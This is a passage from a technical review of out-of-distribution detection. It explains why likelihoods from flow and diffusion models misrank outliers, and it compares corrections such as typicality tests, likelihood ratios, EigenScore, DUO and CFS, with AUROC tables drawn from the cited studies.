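When Serrà and colleagues ranked datasets by their likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by drawings and digits on plain backgrounds. Traffic signs and random noise had the lowest. To test whether simplicity was the cause, they averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, from 1×1 up to the full 32×32. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. Across all the datasets, likelihood also correlated negatively with the size of the losslessly compressed image, with a coefficient below −0.9.

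An identity that Kim and Yoon take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explains why simplicity matters. Let $P$ be the ID distribution, $Q$ the outlier distribution and $P_\theta$ the model, and let $\mathbb{H}$ denote entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P_\theta] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| P_\theta) + \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P)$$

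The detector works only if the left side is positive. Even if the model fits perfectly, so that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| P_\theta)$ is zero, the left side is negative whenever the outliers' entropy is lower than that of the ID data by more than $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| P_\theta)$. This divergence is the average extra code length from encoding the outliers with a model of the ID data instead of their own distribution.

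The Glow figures give a rough estimate of both quantities. A Glow trained on SVHN encodes new SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension, which can serve as an estimate of their entropy, and the CIFAR-10 model encodes them at 2.389. Using the wrong model therefore adds only about 0.33 bits. The entropy gap between the datasets is about 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.41 bits, over four times as large.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the AUROC of the unmodified likelihood was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. Noise of this size changes a typical pixel by two or three of its 256 levels, and the images still show house numbers.

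A related result applies to "constant-volume" flows, whose volume term is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the log-likelihood to second order around the mean image, which CIFAR-10 and SVHN roughly share:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{Tr}\!\big[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big]$$

Here $q$ is SVHN, $p^*$ is CIFAR-10 and $x_0$ is the shared mean. The curvature is negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. The variances, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The expansion is crude, but it correctly predicts that shrinking an image's pixel values towards mid-grey raises its likelihood.

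Ren and colleagues attribute the paradox to background pixels. A black pixel surrounded by other black pixels is easy to predict, and MNIST digits have more black background than most clothing pictures. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood assigned by a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, and maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the background dominated the total.

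They found a similar pattern in bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, a general property of a genome that does little to identify the bacterium. Both findings are compatible with Serrà and colleagues' account, since a large uniform background can make an image simple.

### Local correlations and the choice of prior

To find out why a model of animals and vehicles encodes house numbers in so few bits, Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers. In the formula above, a large scale $s$ raises the volume term, but it also pushes $z$ away from the centre of the latent density unless the shift $t$ nearly cancels the pixels being changed. The network therefore assigns a high likelihood if it can predict those pixels from the ones the layer leaves unchanged. When the layer splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, every pixel to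 be predicted has known neighbours of similar colour, and a RealNVP trained on clothing easily predicted the pixels of a digit.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made the task harder by having each layer predict one half of the image from the other. The second layer still reconstructed the top half of an MNIST digit almost perfectly, though the model had not been trained on digits, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. They call this co-adaptation, and it lets the flow assign high likelihoods to structured images in general.

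Narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$ limited such shortcuts and improved detection. Flows can also separate two datasets when explicitly trained to do so, which amounts to outlier exposure for a density model. Coupling layers can't fully explain the paradox, because PixelCNN, VAEs and ResFlow show it without using them. Models trained by likelihood probably tend to learn local correlations whatever their architecture, because most of the bits in a photograph are in its fine detail.

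Another suspected cause is the prior, since a single Gaussian may be too simple a latent density for a dataset with ten kinds of object. Nalisnick and colleagues show that, for constant-volume flows, replacing the Gaussian with any other log-concave density, such as a Laplace or logistic one, doesn't change the sign of the second-order result. In the ordinary Glow, the latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term made the overall likelihood higher for SVHN. Autoregressive models have no latent prior. These results don't rule out that a mixture with several peaks, which is not log-concave, would help, but they make the prior an unlikely main cause.

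### The typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, question whether ID inputs should have the highest density in the first place. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The log density at a point with distance $r$ from the origin is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2} \log 2\pi - \tfrac{r^2}{2}$$

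For a random sample from a 3,072-dimensional standard normal distribution, the squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \cdot 3072} \approx 78$. A typical sample therefore lies about 55.4 from the origin, and its log density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats lower than at the origin (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits). This means the probability density at the origin is about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical sample.

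Yet fewer than one sample in a trillion comes within a distance of 50 of the origin, because a thin shell of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{3071}$. The shell at 55.4 therefore has more than $10^{5000}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at 1, which far outweighs its lower density. If the origin is a plain grey image, the model gives that image the highest density but practically never generates it.

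The region where samples do fall is the typical set. For a sequence of $N$ independent inputs, it consists of those whose average negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy:

$$\left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) - \mathbb{H}[p] \right| \leq \epsilon$$

For one draw from the standard normal, this reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert 3072 - r^2 \rvert \leq \epsilon$, which defines a shell around the radius of 55.4. On this account, an SVHN image is like the grey image in that its density is too high for a CIFAR-10 photograph. This is consistent with the observation that samples from Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that directions with little variance can dominate the likelihood, so an outlier that is closer to the peak along those directions can have a higher likelihood than the training data.

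The account doesn't cover all outliers. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images peaked at almost the same value as those of the CelebA faces. By this definition, those images are as typical as the training data.

### Ratios and compression

Ren and colleagues remove the background by comparing two models. They train one on the original data. For the other, they replace a randomly chosen 10–20% of the values in each training example with random ones, which destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics, and train the same architecture on the result. The score is the difference between the log-likelihoods. If an input divides into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that are independent, then

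$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)} \approx \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

The background cancels if both models capture it equally well. With MNIST as the outliers for FashionMNIST, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, compared with 0.942 for the Mahalanobis score on a small classifier. With SVHN as the outliers for CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

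The DNA test by Ren and colleagues is arguably the best evidence for generative detectors, because it is closer to a real use. The ID data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood ratio reached an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.626 for the plain likelihood, 0.525 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. An AUROC of 0.755 still leaves many errors, and Ren and colleagues used outlier data to tune the corruption rate, taken from 60 other classes of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016.

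Serrà and colleagues' correction needs no additional model. They compress the image with a lossless format such as PNG or FLIF and let $L(x)$ be the file size in bits per dimension. Up to its sign, their score is

$$S_{\text{comp}}(x) = L(x) + \frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$$

This is the number of bits that the model saves over the compressor. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 4.5 bits with the compressor and 3.5 with the model, while an image of a house number takes 2.8 and 2.4. The savings are 1.0 and 0.4, so the photograph now scores higher. A compressor implicitly assigns the probability $2^{-D L(x)}$ to an image, so this score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model.

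The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
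| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row is a check and should be 0.5 because its images are ID. Serrà and colleagues compared each outlier set with the training images rather than with new ID images, so part of Glow's apparent success arises because it scores images it was trained on differently from new ones. This bias is small for PixelCNN++, whose AUROC on the near-OOD sets is 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and 0.589 for Tiny ImageNet. In OpenOOD, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.906 on outliers from the same two datasets. These results don't support the hope that a density model would detect outliers that a classifier's features miss, at least for models from 2019.

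*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the approach to diffusion models, whose likelihoods also depend on complexity, by using a complexity-corrected ratio. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a geometric variant that supplements the likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the modelled data can vary around the input.

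### Testing for typicality and combining statistics

The typicality test rejects inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training set. They compute the same average for a batch of $M$ test images and reject the batch if the two averages differ by more than a threshold. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size $M$ from held-out ID data and choose the distance that 99% of them stay within.

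With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave NotMNIST letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the NotMNIST batches at every reported batch size. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all ID or all OOD.

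Combining several statistics might help when one isn't enough. A flow provides at least three for each image: the likelihood, the latent density and the volume term. The image's compressed size can be a fourth. A second, much smaller density model fitted to these statistics on ID data can then detect unusual combinations, even if each value looks ordinary on its own.

Kim and Yoon compared all these corrections on ResFlow, using single images. The table shows six of their ten dataset pairs, with the ID dataset named first. The score in the last row is the highest cosine similarity between the test image's features and those of any training image. These features come from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, so the score uses no generative model.

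| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | FashionMNIST / MNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
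| Several statistics | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.849 | 0.993 | 0.685 | 0.992 |
| Feature similarity | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every correction fixes the failure on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but falls below 0.5 on some other pair of datasets. Typicality falls below 0.5 on CelebA because the CelebA faces have likelihoods closer to the CIFAR-10 average than most CIFAR-10 photographs do. The complexity correction fails when the ID data are simple digits and the outliers are more complex images of clothing, which the plain likelihood detects well. A user who knew what kind of outlier to expect could choose a suitable correction, but generative detectors were meant to work without that knowledge.

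Likelihood also gives a surprising result on FashionMNIST against MNIST, scoring 0.880 in Kim and Yoon's experiment but 0.089 with Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and used a different model, so the paradox evidently depends on more than the pair of datasets.

Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, adds Gaussian noise to each test image before the flow evaluates it, with more noise for images whose features are less similar to the training data. The noise raises the entropy of the outliers, and SPEM's AUROC is at least 0.92 on all ten pairs. However, the feature similarity alone does as well or better on nine of them. SPEM also works about equally well if the flow receives only the noise, so most of the detection seems to come from the pretrained features. The flow did improve detection in a simulation that replaced the similarity with random values that separated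 the groups only moderately, raising AUROC from about 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82.

### Does density depend on the coordinates?

The explanations so far all allow that a better model might solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density isn't enough. Whether an object is an outlier shouldn't depend on how it is recorded. An invertible function $f$ loses no information, so a detector with unlimited data should classify $f(x)$ the same way as $x$. Density doesn't meet this condition, because by the change-of-variables formula, the density at $f(x)$ is the density at $x$ divided by the factor by which $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

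Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. Density is lowest near 0, so a detector that accepts the densest 95% of the data rejects everything below $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. If we record $u = x^2$ instead, we divide the density by the derivative, $2x$, so $u$ has density $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere and density no longer ranks the points. A typicality test also fails, because every point now has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a map to a uniform density exists in any number of dimensions.

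Another choice of variable reverses the ranking, even though the underlying objects are the same. With $v = 1 - \sqrt{1 - x^2}$, the density becomes $2(1 - v)$, which is highest at 0. The density at $x = 0.1$ rises from 0.2 to 1.99, while the density at $x = 0.9$ falls from 1.8 to 0.87.

The typical-set example also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. If we describe the 3,072-dimensional normal by its radius and angles, the density gains a factor of $r^{3071}$ and peaks along the radius at about 55.4, where the samples are. A simple density threshold would then reject the origin.

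One reply is that likelihood ratios avoid the objection, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. With a uniform background in the example, the ratio is $2x/1 = 2x$ in the original coordinate. In $u$, the background density becomes $1/(2x)$ and the ratio is again $2x$. But the ranking now depends on the background. If the background density were $3x^2$ instead, the ratio would be $2/(3x)$ and the ranking would reverse. Choosing a background therefore means assuming something about the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh would accept this, since they want the assumptions behind a detector to be stated openly.

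Likelihood still depends on how images are represented when they are stored as discrete values. Le Lan and Dinh limit their argument to continuous inputs, and relabelling a finite set of image files one-to-one leaves the probability of each file unchanged. But someone has to decide how finely to record brightness, and a format with more levels for dark tones would divide the probability of a dark scene among more files.

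A more practical defence is that a density could still work well in a representation chosen to suit the task, even though the objection rules out a guarantee. Kirichenko and colleagues report that flows detect outliers better when trained on high-level features than on pixels. Such a flow does not need the Gaussian assumption of the Mahalanobis score, but it can only detect differences that the features capture.

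## Detecting outliers with diffusion models

The detectors in the previous section reduce an image to its density, or to a few numbers derived from it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so a detector can also measure how accurately the model restores an image or how the network responds internally to it. A diffusion model's likelihood can fail to detect outliers as badly as a flow's. In *SCOPED*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) list an AUROC of 0.091 for this likelihood with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers, citing Heng and colleagues (2024).

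### Noise, denoising and the score function

Each training step takes a clean image $x$, picks a noise level $\sigma$ and adds Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A network called the denoiser takes the noisy image $x_\sigma$ and returns an estimate $h(x_\sigma)$ of the clean image $x$. Training minimises the squared difference between $h(x_\sigma)$ and $x$. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best possible estimate is their average, weighted by how plausible each is. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and denoises it in many small steps.

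Denoising also reveals the shape of the data distribution. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, build on a classical identity for the ideal denoiser, known as Tweedie's formula:

$$h(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy images. Its log gradient, $\nabla \log p_\sigma$, is the score function, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. The name is unrelated to a detector's score. For example, suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma = 1$. Noisy values then have a variance of 2, so at $x_\sigma = 3$ the score function is −3/2, and the denoiser returns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

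A little noise hides only an image's fine detail, while heavy noise leaves only its coarse layout, so the noise level determines which properties of the image a detector tests.

### Rebuilding a noisy or masked image

The most direct detector adds noise to a test image, removes it with a model trained on ID data, and rejects the image if the result differs too much from the original. DDPM-OOD, by Graham and colleagues (2023), does this from several starting noise levels, because a single level may be so low that the model restores even OOD images accurately, or so high that it alters ID images too. It standardises the error at each level by the mean and standard deviation for ID images, then averages the results. LMD, by Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues (2023), instead hides part of the image and has the model fill it in.

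Both methods assume that the model restores ID images better than outliers. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this can be false even for an ideal denoiser. Let $h_P$ be the ideal denoiser for the ID distribution $P$, and $h_Q$ the one for the outliers $Q$. In the notation above, the gap in reconstruction error is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\lVert x - h_P\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_P\lVert x - h_P\rVert^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}_Q\lVert x - h_Q\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_P\lVert x - h_P\rVert^2\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q\lVert h_P - h_Q\rVert^2$$

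The last term is the nonnegative penalty for using the wrong denoiser. The bracket compares how hard the two datasets are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser. If the outliers are much easier to denoise, the bracket is negative and can outweigh the penalty, which gives the outliers the lower error. This decomposition closely resembles the identity behind the likelihood paradox, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy.

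Javid and colleagues estimated both terms with trained denoisers, using SVHN as the outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both pairs, the penalty offset only 18–51% of the advantage that SVHN images had from being easier to denoise.

An example with two clusters of ID data shows how this happens. Suppose ID values are −1 or +1 with equal probability and every outlier is 0. The ideal ID denoiser is $h(x_\sigma) = \tanh(x_\sigma/\sigma^2)$. When the noise is heavy, $x_\sigma$ contains little information about the original value, so the denoiser returns something near 0, the outlier's value.

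| Noise level | Squared error, ID | Squared error, outlier | Remaining variance, ID | Remaining variance, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

When ranked by error, the outlier looks more normal than the ID data at $\sigma = 2$, but the order is right again at $\sigma = 0.5$. The last two columns give the average variance of the clean value under the ID model, given the noisy value. This variance is larger for the outlier at both noise levels, though only slightly at $\sigma = 2$. Javid and colleagues prove a similar result for ID data on two parallel sheets in many dimensions, with the outliers halfway between them.

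Reconstruction can work where the plain squared error fails. DDPM-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one of the two pairs on which Javid and colleagues found the squared error inverted. Its several starting levels may help, and its use of perceptual quality, which Shoushtari and colleagues mention in describing the method, may help too.

### Following the path through the noise levels

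Another option is to use the noise that the model predicts instead of the restored image. MSMA, a method from 2021, records the size of the predicted noise at about ten noise levels and fits a density to these sizes on ID data. It treats an input as an outlier if its set of sizes is unusual, whether the sizes are too large or too small.

DiffPath, by Heng and colleagues, instead follows one image along a path from clean to noisy. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-implementation of the algorithm. At each noise level, the model splits the image into an estimated clean image and estimated noise. The detector computes one number from the estimated noise, such as its mean square, and recombines the two estimates at the next, higher noise level. After ten levels, it summarises the ten numbers and the changes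 between them in six statistics. It fits a Gaussian to these statistics on ID images and rejects images with a low density under it.

The density fit makes the test two-sided, like the typicality test for flows. It also lets one diffusion model serve many ID datasets, since only the small Gaussian has to change. Heng and colleagues used a model trained on celebrity faces even when the ID data were house numbers. But Barkley and colleagues note that DiffPath's developers chose its settings by trying them on OOD benchmarks, so its published results come from a detector tuned using outliers.

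### Curvature and covariance

SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, needs only two noise levels. At each it compares the squared length of the score function with the curvature of the log density:

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr} \nabla^2 \log p(x)}$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from $p$, so typical inputs should have a ratio near 1. For the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the ratio is $T(x) = \lVert x \rVert^2/3072$. It is close to 1 in the typical set and 0 at the origin, so a test based on this ratio rejects the origin, the point that a likelihood test would accept most readily.

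Computing the trace exactly would require thousands of derivatives, so SCOPED estimates it. It multiplies the Jacobian of the score function by a random vector, then takes the dot product of the result with the same vector. This estimate equals the trace on average and takes about as much compute as one more pass through the network. The detector then fits a smooth density to the ID values of $T$ at each of two noise levels and uses whichever result more strongly indicates an outlier.

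EigenScore measures the remaining variance from the two-cluster example. For images, this is a covariance matrix whose largest eigenvalues belong to the directions in which the model is least certain of the clean image. The slope of the denoiser gives the matrix:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] = \sigma^2 \, \frac{\partial h(x_\sigma)}{\partial x_\sigma}$$

The algorithm changes the noisy image slightly in a random direction, measures the change in the output, and uses it as the next direction. After a few rounds, this converges on the directions of greatest uncertainty. Shoushtari and colleagues add the three largest eigenvalues, repeat this for 20 random draws of noise at several noise levels, and standardise the results on ID data.

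They motivate the method by arguing that the ID denoiser's error is larger on outliers on average. However, their proof compares two denoisers on the same images, while a detector applies one denoiser to two kinds of image, so the proof leaves out the bracketed term in the identity above. Their experiments are much better evidence for using the eigenvalues than this argument is. With the same noise levels and repetitions, the average AUROC over twelve dataset pairs was 0.652 for the squared error and 0.834 for EigenScore.

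EigenScore's headline average is higher, at 0.869, but Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels and the averaging separately for each pair, on validation sets that included 500 outliers. The 0.834 comes from fixed settings, so it is the fairer estimate of performance when the type of outlier isn't known in advance.

### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO measures a similar signal in an intermediate layer of the denoiser, before the output. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records the layer's responses. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these responses, averaged over three noise levels. To choose the layer without using outliers, Javid and colleagues rotate and flip ID images and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates these from the originals. The final score is a weighted sum of sensitivity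 and reconstruction error, both standardised on ID data.

A small example of theirs shows why sensitivity can add information to features. Suppose ID values are uniform between 0 and 1, and outliers are uniform between 2 and 2.5. A feature that maps an ID value $x$ to $x$ and an outlier to $2(x - 2)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for both groups, so no detector that sees only the feature can separate them. The feature's sensitivity, which here is its slope, separates them perfectly because it is 1 for ID values and 2 for outliers. The dogs whose classifier features coincided with those of cats might also differ in sensitivity, though nobody has shown that they do.

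Adding reconstruction error to the score can help or hurt detection. Suppose the outliers average three standard deviations above the ID mean in sensitivity but one standard deviation below it in reconstruction error. If the two signals are uncorrelated and weighted equally, combining them shrinks the gap from 3 standard deviations to about 1.4. Javid and colleagues prove that the best weighting is never worse than either signal alone, but finding it requires knowing how the outliers shift both signals, and DUO has to set the weight from ID data only.

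### Results on shared dataset pairs

The AUROCs below come from Javid and colleagues, who compared the detectors on twelve pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Each pair lists the ID dataset first. GEPC checks whether the denoiser treats flipped or rotated copies of an image consistently.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | Average of 12 pairs | Network evaluations |
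|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.584 | 1,000 |
| DDPM-OOD (2023) | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.944 | 0.496 | 0.817 | 350 |
| LMD (2023) | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.821 | 0.595 | 0.771 | 10,000 |
| DiffPath (2024) | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.729 | 0.887 | 0.784 | 10 |
| SCOPED (2025) | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.658 | 0.821 | 0.756 | about 4 |
| GEPC (2026) | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.784 | 16 |
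| EigenScore (2025) | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.810 | 0.427 | 0.838 | 7,000 |
| DUO (2026) | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.897 | 197 |

The evaluation counts for the likelihood and SCOPED are from Barkley and colleagues. On one A100 graphics card, LMD took 191 seconds per image, EigenScore took 9.5 and DUO took 0.28. DUO uses many more evaluations than DiffPath but runs about as fast, because its 192 probes (32 directions, two signs, three noise levels) are independent and can run in parallel.

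On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the older methods score only slightly above chance. EigenScore and DUO do clearly better, but they lose most of that advantage when the two datasets swap roles. Both do poorly on CIFAR-100 against celebrity faces, a far-OOD pair on which DiffPath does well, and EigenScore's 0.427 is below chance. EigenScore's eigenvalues may share some of the denoising error's bias towards images that are easy to denoise, because the full remaining variance, averaged over ID images, equals that error.

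Published figures for the same method on the same pair of datasets can differ widely. With SVHN as the ID data and CelebA as the outliers, DiffPath scores 0.328 in the comparison by Javid and colleagues and 0.979 in the one by Barkley and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD scores 0.944 in the first comparison and 0.390 in the second. Barkley and colleagues took their figures for other methods from Heng and colleagues, and the experiments use different diffusion models and resize images differently.

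### How much comes from the model and how much from the score

Rouzoumka and colleagues tried to separate the two by computing several scores with the same frozen diffusion models. They used one model trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CelebA from each of two families, improved diffusion, which uses a fixed list of noise levels, and EDM, which accepts any level. They matched the noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio and averaged the AUROC over twelve dataset pairs with CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA as the ID data.

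Their own score, CFS, uses the network's internal features from a single pass with little noise. For two layers, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, it computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel. It then measures how far each number lies from its ID mean, in units of its ID variance, and averages the results. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations and class labels.

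| Score | CIFAR-10 model, improved diffusion | CIFAR-10 model, EDM | CelebA model, improved diffusion | CelebA model, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| GEPC | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| MSMA | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| CFS | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |

Each row of the table is a different score, and each column is a different model. The score matters more. On every model, the averages of the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.33, while changing the model moves the average by 0.03 to 0.16. Still, the effect of the model can easily exceed the gains claimed for new methods. DUO leads EigenScore by 0.06, and CFS leads the next-best score by 0.03 on one model and 0.14 on another.

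The low figures for DDPM-OOD call for some caution. When SVHN is the ID data, neither model has learned to restore house numbers, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an image is ID. DDPM-OOD normally uses a model trained on the ID data, and it averaged 0.817 that way. Rouzoumka and colleagues also measured its error as a plain mean square. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that reconstruction works poorly with a model trained on other data than that it is a weak score in general. They left out EigenScore and SCOPED because they could not get reliable or affordable reruns.

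CFS also had the advantage of being tested by its inventors. Using published figures instead of reruns, CFS averaged 0.935 with a CelebA model, and DiffPath averaged 0.931. CFS averaged 0.962 with a model trained on ImageNet, so broader training data may help.

More varied training data doesn't always help, however. Barkley and colleagues also applied SCOPED to recorded movements of simulated robots, where the outliers came from a differently trained controller. For two of the three robots, the most varied recordings consistently produced weaker detectors than the other recordings did. Many of the varied recordings came from controllers still in training, whose erratic movements made the normal data harder to distinguish from the outliers.

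### Diffusion features against classifier features

The success of CFS suggests that diffusion detectors are better seen as a new source of features than as an alternative to feature-based scores. When Rouzoumka and colleagues replaced their simple distance with a nearest-neighbour distance on the same features, the average rose further, to 0.910 on improved diffusion and 0.950 on EDM. They also cite 2025 work by Ding and colleagues and by Järve and colleagues that models density in a representation space instead of in raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier found that a shift in this direction improved flows.

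A denoiser has to restore the whole image, so its features may keep details that a classifier can ignore. It is hard to tell whether this helps on near-OOD images, because none of the four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 includes a classifier's feature-based score as a baseline.

The most comparable figures come from different experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, EigenScore, tuned on outliers, reached 0.884 on CIFAR-100 and 0.973 on Tiny ImageNet, while the nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.906 in OpenOOD.

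The Tiny ImageNet figure may overstate how well DiffPath detects outliers. In the same test by Shoushtari and colleagues, DiffPath scored 0.993 on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.554 on CIFAR-100, although both sets contain similar everyday objects. Tiny ImageNet pictures must be shrunk to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels, and the detector may be responding to traces of the resizing. Barkley and colleagues tried to prevent this in their tests by applying the same blur to both datasets.

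Large pretrained classifiers clearly lead for now with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Fort's pretrained vision transformer reached 0.980 in 2022, compared with 0.657 for DUO. But the same Mahalanobis score averaged only 0.587 on near-OOD images with a ResNet-18 without pretraining, so a diffusion model may well be competitive when neither method uses outside data.

There is even less evidence at higher resolution. Javid and colleagues report an average of 0.999 for DUO with 256×256 photographs of human faces as the ID data, but the outliers were animal faces and microscope images. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, DUO averaged 0.882 against house numbers and textures, both far-OOD. OpenOOD's ImageNet tests use different outlier sets and a classifier that receives larger images. A fair test would train a classifier and a diffusion model on the same images at the same resolution,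 apply the same nearest-neighbour distance to the features of both, and use near-OOD images resized in the same way.

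## Training a classifier on auxiliary outliers

A generative detector has to model everything that makes an image ID, whereas outlier exposure needs only cues that distinguish ID inputs from others. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) accept that modelling the full data distribution is difficult, but argue that a network can learn useful cues by training on examples of both. Their central claim is that these cues carry over to kinds of outlier the network has never seen.

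Suppose we train the cat-dog classifier with photographs of furniture, streets and food as outliers. To distinguish these from cats and dogs, it has to represent properties that cats and dogs share and other things lack, which ordinary training does not encourage. These properties could help it reject an aeroplane, even if the auxiliary set contains no aircraft.

Training on one kind of outlier can help a classifier detect even very different kinds. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a classifier of SVHN house numbers to natural photographs, its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 0.964 to 0.998.

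### The loss and the first results

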